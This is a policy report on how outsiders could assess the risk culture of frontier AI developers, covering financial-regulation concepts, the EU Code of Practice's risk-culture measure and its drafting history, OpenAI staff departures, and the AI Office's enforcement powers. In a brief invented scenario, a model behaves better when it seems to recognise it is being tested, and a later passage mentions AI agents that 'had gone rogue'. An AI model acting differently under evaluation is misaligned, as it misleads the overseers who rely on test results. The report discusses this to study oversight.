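# External assessment of risk culture at frontier AI developers: what rules and proposals require and who would check

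## What risk culture is and why outsiders would assess it

Risk culture is the shared habits, incentives and expectations that shape how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. People in nuclear power and aviation usually call much the same thing safety culture. Those industries and banking had used the idea for years before anyone applied it to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now commit, under its Measure 8.3, to promote a healthy risk culture.

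Much of the vocabulary of risk culture comes from financial regulators. In its final guidance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), an international body that coordinates them, took risk culture to mean an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours around risk. The consultation draft, *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (FSB, 2013), cites an industry definition that gives an assessor more to look for: norms that determine whether people can identify and understand risks, discuss them openly and act on them. Under both documents, supervisors are to judge whether a bank's actual culture helps it manage risk. Neither describes a model culture for every bank to copy, so two quite different cultures could pass.

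### The parts of a risk culture

Tone from the top is what leaders say and do about risk, and what they reward, as staff perceive it. The FSB draft treats the right tone as necessary but far from sufficient, because staff also take their cues from middle managers. For example, a chief executive can send a sincere memo about safety while a manager three levels down praises whoever ships on time.

Challenge means questioning decisions before they are final. An assessor would want to know whether people raise doubts and whether those doubts ever change a decision. That depends largely on the standing of the people whose job is to object. The FSB's indicators include whether a bank's chief risk officer has the same stature as the heads of its business lines, and whether that officer has direct access to the board and uses it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues,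 2025) applies the same idea to AI developers. It recommends that the executive who runs the risk process be someone other than the managers who make the risk decisions, because without an independent adviser, meeting deadlines tends to take priority.

Incentives include pay, promotion and status. A good test from the FSB draft is whether a bank penalises someone who took excessive risk even when the risk made money. The equivalent for an AI developer would be whether it penalises an engineer who skipped a required evaluation before a launch that went well.

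In a speak-up culture, staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation and expect a response. A related term in aviation is "just culture". Whistleblowing is only part of a speak-up culture, and the FSB draft's criteria also include ways to report discomfort about a product without alleging wrongdoing. Campos and colleagues think this is especially important at AI developers, where staff may discover by chance a new hazard that no planned test was designed to find.

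Finally, learning from mistakes means that a company reviews its own and other firms' failures and near misses, and changes something as a result. The FSB warns against scoring any of these parts in isolation. An assessor learns little from a reporting hotline, for example, if everyone's bonus depends on the launch date.

### How culture differs from structure and policy

Governance structure determines who is responsible. Campos and colleagues describe it as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done", with named owners for each risk, a board committee and an internal audit team. Written policy determines what those people must do. At a frontier developer, the main policy is the safety framework, the company's own document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Campos and colleagues list culture as one of six categories under governance. It differs in kind from the other five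 because a board can't adopt a new culture in an afternoon, as it can a new committee or policy.

Suppose a developer's framework forbids release until tests for dangerous capabilities are complete. A vice-president is responsible for the risk, and a board committee gets a report every quarter. Ten days before a launch, a tester notices that the model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test, which casts doubt on the results. She tells her manager, who has watched two colleagues lose their teams after delaying launches, and he logs her observation as a question for the next version. The vice-president then signs a form stating, truthfully, that all required tests are complete. The company has a risk structure and a policy, and nobody has broken a rule, but the warning has had no effect on the launch.

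At least one developer has reportedly fallen short of a safety commitment in practice. OpenAI promised in 2023 to give 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which was meant to keep AI far more capable than people from causing a catastrophe. The team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the magazine that his "vibes" did not match much traditional AI-safety work and that the company would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". The percentage comes from reporters rather than an audit, but someone who had read only the pledge would have been badly misled about the company's priorities.

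Research on banks supports treating culture and structure as separate. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* found the two "distinct but correlated". Behaviour was better where a favourable culture was combined with robust processes. In 95% of the business units studied, staff shared a common view of their unit's culture, whether good or bad, but scores differed between units of the same bank, even within one business line. These findings are interim, show only associations, and come from banks rather than AI companies. If the pattern also holds at AI developers, a single assessment of a whole developer could hide the difference between a careful research group and a careless product team.

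### How bad news gets lost on the way up

The strongest reason to care about culture is that it affects what leaders know about risk. Senior managers make the big decisions, but as Campos and colleagues point out, people several levels below them create much of the risk and are the ones who observe it. Leaders therefore depend on what people below them report. People at each level of management have an incentive to perform well and report good news, so they leave out some of the bad. Senior managers end up with a small fraction of the information they need and systematically underestimate risk. Because bad news is lost more often than good, they can be confident and wrong, whereas random losses would only make them less certain.

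A hypothetical example shows how fast this compounds. Suppose four layers of management separate a testing team from the chief executive, and each layer passes on 95% of the good news it hears and 60% of the bad. If half of the team's findings are good and half are bad, about 81% of the good ones (0.95⁴) and 13% of the bad ones (0.6⁴) reach the chief executive. Roughly 86% of the findings the chief executive hears are then good, even though nobody lied and each layer passed on most of the bad news it received.

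A better board committee does not solve this problem, because it works from the same filtered reports. An outsider who reads only what management chooses to send has the same problem. To find out what is missing, someone has to talk to lower-level staff or look at the original records.

Campos and colleagues make the argument in two sentences and do not measure how strong the filter is at any developer. It may well be weaker in a young company with few management layers, where an engineer can message the chief executive directly. With two layers instead of four, 36% of the bad news in the example would get through. Most of it would still be lost, and fast growth tends to add layers.

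### Why the question reached AI companies

Nuclear regulators have assessed culture for decades, and bank supervisors began to do so seriously after the 2008 financial crisis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its reactor oversight process since 2000, and its assessment manual sets out how staff open and close "cross-cutting issues", a category that includes reluctance to raise safety concerns. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) named weak risk culture as a root cause of the 2008 crisis. In a draft guide for banks, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2024) treated failings in governance and risk culture as warning signals or even a root cause of later trouble.

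At AI companies, departing employees largely raised the question of risk culture. In May 2024 Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned and said that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the superalignment team with Leike, left the same month, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

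The exit agreements that came to light that month are harder evidence than a resignation statement, which is one person's judgement. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who had seen the paperwork, wrote that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, said he had signed only to keep his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his equity to stay free to talk, according to Fortune (2024).

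OpenAI did not contest the main facts. Altman apologised, called the policy one of the few things that had left him "genuinely embarrassed" as head of the company, and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company removed the wording from its standard exit contract, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). It also released most former employees from the agreements and promised not to cancel vested equity whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI made these changes quickly, in about a week, but they followed a press report, and a company with a working speak-up culture would probably have heard the complaint from its staff first. That August, Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research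 on the risks of advanced AI. No document supports this claim, and OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

A more pointed criticism came in October 2026 from David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned over the company's culture. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of the inevitable failures rise as the technology improves, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. He criticized "iterative deployment", which Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) describes as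 releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wanted layered backups like those at nuclear plants and busy airports, and did not think new rules or laws would be enough. He called the culture "broken" in a radio interview with Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also notes that in the preceding weeks the company had cancelled a model over problems found in testing and had stopped training its most advanced models. This is evidence against the view that OpenAI ignores warnings. Robinson could answer that the company was still relying on trial and error, because it stopped only after AI agents had gone rogue.

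That same week, OpenAI parted with three safety researchers in a case that outsiders had almost no way to judge. The company said an internal investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information, in breach of company policy. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, objected that everything depended on what kind of information it was, which OpenAI had not disclosed, according to 爱范儿. He accepted that safety researchers cannot have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. The known facts are consistent with both ordinary security enforcement and retaliation.

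The departures are not confined to one company. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within one week in February 2026, for varying reasons. But resignations are a poor measure of culture, because the people who leave are self-selected and contented colleagues seldom write publicly about their experience. Some online readers of Robinson's piece also wanted people who quit for reasons of conscience to disclose how much company stock they held or had sold. A company's statement about its own culture is no more neutral, which leaves room for an assessor who is neither a disappointed employee nor the employer.

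### Four kinds of outside assessor

Public raters score companies and publish the results. They don't need anyone's permission, and they can score every developer on the same scale. They usually work from *frontier safety frameworks*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 of them and gave 8 developers 10% or less for risk culture. A rater who has only published documents can grade only what a company has written down, and the tester in the invented example above would not appear in those documents.

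Private auditors work under contract with the developer, which can let them interview staff and read internal records. They offer assurance, a reasoned conclusion from someone independent of the work, given with a stated degree of confidence. Campos and colleagues value external auditors because they are not subject to a team's peer pressure and can bring expertise that internal auditors lack. The contract is the weak point, because the client normally has a say in the scope and may decide who reads the result. Outsiders could not check the findings of an independent investigation into the allegations behind the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Altman because, Tech Brew notes, it ended without a written report.

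Regulators have legal powers to obtain information, and the company does not choose them. The FSB draft describes bank supervisors as uniquely placed to assess culture because they have access to people and information across an institution, and it calls for continuous assessment rather than reliance on a single inspection. The ECB interviews board members and staff, according to the law firm Allen & Overy, which also reports the complaint that this exceeds the bank's mandate. Even with such access, culture is hard to assess. In Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014), supervisors said that "the hardware" of controls and processes is much easier to assess than "the software" of values that drive behaviour. One contributor to a Starling Insights report on the supervision of culture in finance says that the prevailing view is that risk culture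 cannot be measured, and that there is a strong drive in the United States to pay it less attention. The contributor thinks this is a mistake.

Licensing authorities decide whether a company may act at all. If a sound risk culture were a licence condition, a developer would have to satisfy the authority before it could train or release a model, or to keep permission it already had. One agency can both license and supervise, as the NRC does for American reactors, but the powers are different. A supervisor typically finds a fault and orders a remedy, while a licensing authority can withhold permission until the company has shown there is no fault. For frontier AI, formal powers of either sort are recent or still only proposed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun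 to turn parts of it into law. Licensing would give an assessor the most leverage, but it would also give everyone inside the company the most reason to make sure the assessor hears good news.

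## What the EU Code of Practice asks of developers on risk culture

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting at the European Commission's request, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

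Risk culture comes near the end of the chapter, in the third and last part of Commitment 8. The first two parts cover who is responsible for systemic risk and what resources those people get, and the wording on culture depends on both parts.

### Who is responsible, and with what resources

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory (a developer that has signed the Code) to define four responsibilities across all levels of its organisation. Oversight means supervising the developer's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping with the risk processes and keeping watch over them. Assurance means giving the board, or another suitable independent body, a reasoned view of whether the processes are adequate.

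The measure also says that a developer is presumed to comply if it divides responsibilities as follows. A board committee or another independent body handles oversight. Executives who run the parts of the business that create the risk, such as the head of research, are responsible for it. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and must not also run research or product development, much as Campos and colleagues recommend. Someone such as the head of internal audit provides assurance, with outside help where appropriate. Small companies may simplify this, for example by giving oversight mainly to one board member.

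Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with one of these responsibilities. These include staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power, which is the resource most particular to AI. Under the Code, an assessor could treat a shortfall in computing power like the one reported at OpenAI's superalignment team as a resource problem, without having to prove anything about culture.

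### The wording of Measure 8.3

Measure 8.3 is one sentence followed by a list of examples. The sentence imposes two duties, which differ in strength and in whom they cover.

The first duty is to "promote a healthy risk culture", which means working towards one, so a developer whose culture is still poor hasn't necessarily broken its commitment if it is making a serious effort. The text does not restrict whose culture is covered, and its examples refer to "staff", "workers" and "any person", so the duty plausibly extends to the whole company. The glossary does not define "healthy", and the chapter, like the FSB's guidance for banks, describes no model culture.

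The second duty is to "take appropriate measures to ensure" that certain people approach systemic risk in a certain way. The company commits only to taking the measures, even though "ensure" suggests a guaranteed result. If a chief risk officer approves a dangerous release, the assessor asks under 8.3 what the company had done to prevent the attitude behind that decision.

The Code uses "appropriate" in a stricter sense than ordinary speech. Its glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, so a company can't justify a measure by convenience alone. But the glossary weakens this standard by defining best practice as whatever the providers of these models accept as best. If developers have not settled on a good way to survey staff about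 safety, an assessor has no accepted practice to hold any of them to.

The second duty covers only people the company has given responsibilities under Measure 8.1. They include the board committee that oversees risk, the executives responsible for managing it, the chief risk officer, the internal auditors and the relevant operational teams. In the earlier invented example of a warning lost before a launch, the duty clearly covers the vice-president who signed the form. It also covers the tester and her manager if the company gave their team a role in managing systemic risk, which is hard to avoid if the team tests for dangerous capabilities. A marketing manager who lobbies for an early launch probably has no such role, so only the general duty to promote a healthy culture applies to him. Developers might therefore be tempted to assign responsibilities narrowly, but Measure 8.1 limits this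 by requiring them at every level.

These people are to take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". "Reasoned" most naturally means that they can give reasons, with evidence, for accepting or refusing a risk. Another part of the Code supports this reading by requiring signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. An approval with no recorded reason would reflect badly on the developer even if the launch went well.

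"Balanced" is harder to interpret. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explained a similar phrase by naming three faults, which were being inappropriately risk-seeking, risk-ignorant or risk-averse. Under that wording, a developer could have cited the Code against a safety team it found too cautious. The final version omits the explanation. This may only be tidying, since "balanced" already implies that a person can err in either direction. But one of the examples that follow concerns discouraging "excessive systemic-risk-taking", and none mentions excessive caution. The recitals, introductory statements that guide interpretation, endorse both proportionality and the precautionary principle, so they don't settle the matter. The safest reading is probably that "balanced" describes how someone weighs the evidence. On that reading, an assessor should not mark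 a company down merely for delaying a release.

### The seven indicators

The Code then lists seven "examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture". Most correspond to things bank supervisors already look for, though the Code's versions are often narrower.

The Code lists tone from the top first, and its one example is leaders clearly communicating the company's safety framework to staff. Communicating the framework is the easiest part of setting the tone, and the example leaves out what leaders reward.

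The Code next lists "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". The word "allowing" makes this easy to satisfy, because a developer can do so even if no objection ever changes a decision.

The third indicator is that staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk have incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions. It is unclear whether this covers the bonus of a product manager who has no part in risk assessment. It should at least cover heads of research or product who own risks under Measure 8.1, and their incentives probably matter most.

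The fourth indicator is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, aware of the channels for doing so and familiar with the framework. Running a survey isn't enough to meet it, because the results must show these things. However, the Code sets no frequency, response rate or pass mark, and a company may run the survey itself. For example, 85% of a developer's 2,000 employees might say they are comfortable raising concerns, but only half of its 40-person evaluation team. The company-wide figure would look healthy, although many of the people most likely to see a dangerous result would be uneasy about reporting it.

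Fifth, staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on the reports appropriately. The number of reports is hard to interpret on its own, because many reports might mean that staff trust the channel or that a lot is going wrong, and none might mean that all is well or that staff are afraid to report. The company's response to each report is more informative.

The sixth indicator is that the company informs workers once a year about its whistleblower protection policy and makes the policy easy to find, for example on its website. If a company publishes the policy, outsiders can read it without anyone's cooperation. But they will learn little about culture from its existence, and the indicator sets no minimum content for it.

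The last and most detailed indicator is that the signatory does not retaliate against people who provide information about systemic risks. Retaliation can be direct or indirect, and includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and creating a hostile work environment. The protection covers "any person" who got the information through work for the signatory, which seems to include contractors and former employees. The person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but it need not turn out to be true.

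The text is unclear about whether it protects people who speak to the public or only those who report to authorities. It refers to a person "publishing or providing information" to "competent authorities". People don't normally publish to an authority, so "publishing" may stand alone and cover public statements. The difference matters for terms like those in OpenAI's old exit agreements. Cancelling a former employee's vested equity because she had written publicly about a systemic risk would be retaliation under the broad reading, but not under the narrow one unless she had gone to a regulator.

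### Examples without a presumption of compliance

The seven indicators in Measure 8.3 are examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory may rely on some of them, all of them or different evidence altogether. A developer that has never surveyed its staff has not broken the Code for that reason alone. Measures 8.1 and 8.2, unlike Measure 8.3, introduce their lists with variations of "including". Under the glossary, "including" and its grammatical variations introduce the minimum that a term requires, so a signatory must define all four responsibilities and provide all four kinds of resource.

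The Code therefore gives non-retaliation the same formal status as a staff survey. A company could punish an employee for contacting the authorities and still claim a healthy risk culture by pointing to the other six indicators. That claim should fail, because signatories accept in the recitals that every measure must be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Punishing people for reporting such risks defeats that purpose. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would have to make this argument, which would have been unnecessary if the Code had prohibited retaliation outright.

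Measure 8.3 has no equivalent of the clause in Measure 8.1 under which a signatory that adopts a specified arrangement is "presumed" to comply. A developer therefore can't establish compliance just by satisfying all seven indicators, nor can the AI Office prove a failure just by pointing to a missing one. Both have to argue from the facts about the particular company, and competent assessors could reasonably disagree.

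Even the presumption in Measure 8.1 concerns only compliance with the Code. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that Article 55(2) of the AI Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but that a legal presumption of conformity comes only from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has formally recognised. A signatory that fulfils Commitment 8 therefore has good evidence, but no guarantee, that it meets its legal duties. The distinction began to matter in practice in 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

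### How the measure relates to whistleblower law

The Code leaves existing whistleblower law intact. Under its fourth recital, Measure 8.3 is "without prejudice to" Directive 2019/1937, the EU's general law on protecting whistleblowers, and to the national laws that implement it. A company that breaches the directive cannot defend itself by showing that it followed Measure 8.3. The directive's protections also remain mandatory, even though companies may choose among the measure's indicators.

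The Code's last indicator overlaps only in part with the directive. It covers more kinds of information but has much less legal force. The AI Act extends the directive to people who report infringements of the Act, while the indicator applies to information about systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken a law. The indicator therefore covers an engineer who fears that a model could soon help someone build a biological weapon, even though she may not know of any rule that her employer has broken.

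In their statement, the chairs who led the Code's drafting gave whistleblower protection as an example of a remaining legal gap and recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for AI-related disclosures. They wanted people who used it to be able to communicate anonymously and to have the same rights as those who report to national authorities, including response deadlines and clarity about trade secrets. A company's own culture can't provide such a channel or these rights.

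### How the wording changed between drafts

The final text on culture resulted from a dispute over how prescriptive the Code should be. The second draft, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, contained key performance indicators (KPIs). Some stakeholders objected that the commitment on responsibility was too prescriptive, partly because they took the KPIs to be compulsory, which the drafters had not intended. Others asked which existing standards they could use to show compliance.

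The drafters responded in March 2025 with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which dropped the KPIs. It stated the commitment's overall goal and gave specific ways to meet it, while allowing others. For risk culture, it listed five "signs" of good health and included a presumption of compliance for companies that followed certain standards. The table compares that version with the final one.

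| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to risk | "Measured and balanced", with three faults to avoid | "Reasoned and balanced", with no explanation |
| Tone from the top | No illustration | Leaders clearly communicate the framework |
| Challenge | "Effective" communication and challenge | "Clear" communication and challenge |
| Incentives | Rewards for caution and for flagging risks | No mention of rewards; adds independence and unbiased assessment |
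| Staff surveys | Awareness, comfort and understanding | Nearly the same |
| Reporting channels | Active use and appropriate action | The same |
| Yearly notice to workers | Separate commitment, about an AI Office mailbox if one exists | Example, about the company's own policy |
| Retaliation | Separate commitment, protecting "any worker" | Example, protecting "any person" and listing forms of retaliation |
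| Presumption of compliance | Yes, through ISO or NIST documents | None |

The most consequential change concerned retaliation. In the March draft, Commitment II.13 was a separate promise not to retaliate against workers who gave information about systemic risks to the AI Office or national authorities. In the final July version, non-retaliation is the last example in a list. The wording improved, since it covers more people and describes retaliation in far more detail. But the narrower commitment would probably be worth more to an employee deciding whether to speak up, because her employer may choose not to rely on the example.

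The yearly notice to workers changed in a similar way. An earlier draft required developers to tell workers about a mailbox at the regulator, if one existed, while the final text requires developers to tell them about the company's own policy. The regulator's address is more useful to an employee who distrusts her employer.

Removing the presumption, however, probably strengthened the measure. Under the third draft, a company could have satisfied it by following part of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, or two risk-management documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These documents are written for organisations of all kinds, and a company could have written procedures to match them without much change in how its managers treat bad news. A general recital still allows signatories to use international standards as far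 as these cover the chapter's provisions, but following a standard no longer automatically satisfies the measure on culture.

The March text gave two examples of good incentives, rewards for cautious behaviour and rewards for flagging risks internally. Their removal is harder to defend than the other cuts, because an assessor could have asked to see an example of either. The final text describes what incentives should achieve and leaves the company to decide what form they take.

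The third draft's stated principles suggest why the drafters avoided firm metrics. They wanted measures that would withstand attempts at circumvention, partly by avoiding unnecessary proxies. That caution makes sense for culture. If the legal test were a score of 80% on a staff survey, managers would have a reason to focus on raising the score, perhaps by reminding staff beforehand how much depended on it. But without a firm metric, nobody can tell in advance how much evidence is enough.

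### The Commission's 2026 study of Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8. The official record credits it to DG CNECT, the Commission department that contains the AI Office, rather than to individual researchers. The study covers how to interpret the commitment and, in particular, what providers should prioritise when they implement it.

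The study's status matters because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act. The official record does not describe the study as such guidance, and a study does not amend the Code or bind a court. Still, a developer would want a good reason to depart from an interpretation published under the name of the department its supervisor belongs to.

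The study interprets the commitment using the usual methods of EU law, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies two general principles, proportionality and *effet utile*, the idea that a provision should have practical effect. It then compares the three measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and makes recommendations based on the results.

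The study's abstract applies the second duty in Measure 8.3, on a reasoned and balanced approach, to "those actors", meaning the people with responsibilities under Measure 8.1. This supports the view that the second duty covers a defined group and not the whole workforce.

The two principles would also help decide how many indicators are enough. *Effet utile* counts against a developer that emails its whistleblower policy to staff once a year and calls that a risk culture, because the measure would then achieve almost nothing. But proportionality is a reason not to expect a 60-person company to maintain the same set of surveys and reporting channels as one with thousands of employees.

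The study sets implementation priorities for all three measures, but it analyses 8.2 and 8.3 in less depth and provides a detailed checklist only for 8.1. Its stated reason is that 8.1 most needs clarification, which is debatable. Measure 8.1 does have the most components to fit together, and a company that gets the roles wrong will struggle with everything else. But 8.1 already describes what counts as compliance, and 8.3 does not. A compliance officer would probably know what to do about the risk committee and still be unsure what to do about risk culture.

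### What developers and METR have published

Signatories' public accounts of how they follow the Code are the natural place to look for a response on culture. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that at the end of July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code. Such an account is useful for holding a company to its word later, but it is no better as evidence of culture than any other self-description.

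A signatory's safety framework may also contain little about culture without breaching the Code. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk, which is the subject of Measure 8.1, but does not list culture separately. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The lack of a section on culture in a public document therefore doesn't show that the company has ignored Measure 8.3.

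METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also includes risk culture in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer. METR based the template mainly on the Code and revised it in November 2025 to take account of California's law on frontier AI. Section 6.3, "Promotion of a healthy risk culture", appears alongside sections on responsibilities, resources and readiness for serious incidents.

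METR's template has a key that separates the passages a framework must contain from those METR added for other reasons. METR interprets the Code's general requirement to describe risk processes as covering Commitments 2 to 6. It puts processes relevant to Measures 7 to 10, which include culture, among the material that does not derive directly from the legal requirements for a framework. This reading is the more natural one because, although Measure 1.1 refers to Commitment 8 as a whole, it does so only in connection with allocating responsibility. A developer that follows the template would still include a culture section, which would give outsiders something to hold it to.

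METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code, and says it does not believe the template is state-of-the-art or reduces risks to acceptable levels. An assessor could reasonably use section 6.3 to see where a statement on culture belongs, but should look elsewhere for a benchmark of healthy culture.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives companies credit for committing to build a strong risk culture or for including components of one, such as risk training and safety drills. Most companies scored low. But the Code does not clearly require a section on culture, so the scores are better evidence of what developers choose to publish than of how their staff behave.

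Measure 8.3 applies only to companies that have accepted it. More than two dozen had signed the Code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A developer that has not signed must still assess and mitigate systemic risk under the AI Act, but it has made no commitment about its risk culture.

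The Commission once had a possible way around this because the Act let it give a code general validity across the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, has since removed that power on the reasoning that codes "have limited legal effect".

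## How the EU AI Office can check the risk-culture measure

To check Measure 8.3, the AI Office would start with the documents that signatories must already send it. These mostly concern models, and a developer can complete nearly all of them without mentioning its risk culture.

### What the AI Office receives without asking

Under Measure 1.4, a developer must give the AI Office unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of approving it. It is not entirely clear whether the framework must cover culture, although METR's template suggests it need not. Measure 1.1 requires a high-level description of the company's processes for mitigating systemic risk. The glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, counts "governance mitigations" under Commitments 7 to 10 as part of mitigation, which would include Measure 8.3. But Measure 1.1 mentions responsibilities separately,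 which favours METR's narrower reading. Even if the framework must cover culture, one sentence saying that the company surveys its staff might be enough.

The developer must also provide a Model Report by the time it releases a model. It can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The report doesn't have to cover culture, but it must include two relevant items, an account of how the company decided to go ahead and a description of the resources its evaluators had, including time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Developers generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. If testing time fell from 20 days to six over three releases, the AI Office would have decent evidence that the company was putting launch dates ahead of testing, regardless of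 what its leaders said about safety.

Serious incident reports could be more informative. A first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and later reports must include a root-cause analysis that covers any failures of risk mitigations. Governance counts as a mitigation, so if a company attributed an incident to a faulty filter but left out that it had ignored an engineer's warning about the filter, its analysis would arguably be incomplete. But the company writes the analysis itself, and only after a serious incident.

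### What it can request under Measure 10.1

Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep records that the AI Office can request. Some describe the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and developers must keep these for at least ten years after release. Developers must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, and of their reasons for relying on a particular practice. This tracking requirement is the best basis in the Code for asking about culture. A developer that cites staff surveys as evidence of a healthy culture should be able to produce them and explain why it chose that method.

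However, the duty is to keep records of what the company does, so a developer that has never run a survey has no results to hand over. The term "key decisions" also leaves out a lot. In the invented case of the tester whose doubts never got past her manager, the vice-president's approval of the launch is plainly a key decision, but the manager's choice to log her warning for the next version may not be. The AI Office could therefore receive a complete and truthful file that doesn't mention the warning.

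The framework assessment is a more promising document. A developer must carry out this assessment at least once a year while it has a model on the market, and must record any time it did not follow its framework, and why. The Code requires developers to send the AI Office updates to the framework but not the assessment behind them, so officials would have to know to ask for it.

### Powers under the AI Act

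Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also had legal powers over providers of general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) lists requests for information, access to models for evaluation, corrective or risk-mitigation measures, and fines. These powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act, and Article 94 gives providers procedural rights. The Act formally gives most of these powers to the European Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office.

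Article 91 is the most useful article for checking risk culture. As adopted in 2024, it lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires and any additional information necessary to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to include survey results, board minutes, bonus criteria and the log of an internal reporting channel, as long as the Commission can explain how they relate to a duty in the Act.

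Article 93, on corrective measures, is awkward to apply to risk culture. In the 2024 text, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but not with Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. It can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only after a model evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk, so a bad staff survey would not be enough. More plausibly, a developer under investigation could offer commitments, perhaps including an outside review of its culture, and the Commission could then make them binding.

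The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines apply only to breaches of the Act, not of the Code, so the Commission would have to show that a poor risk culture had led the developer to fail to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Article 101 also allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to information requests, and such a case might be easier to prove. Suppose the Commission asked a developer for all its survey results and the developer left out a poor result from its evaluation team. The Commission could fine the developer even if nobody agreed on what a healthy culture is.

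The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A case could run as follows:

1. The Commission gathers information, which it may do before it formally opens proceedings.
2. If it is considering a fine, it opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings.
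3. The developer has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
4. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if it had relied on misleading information.

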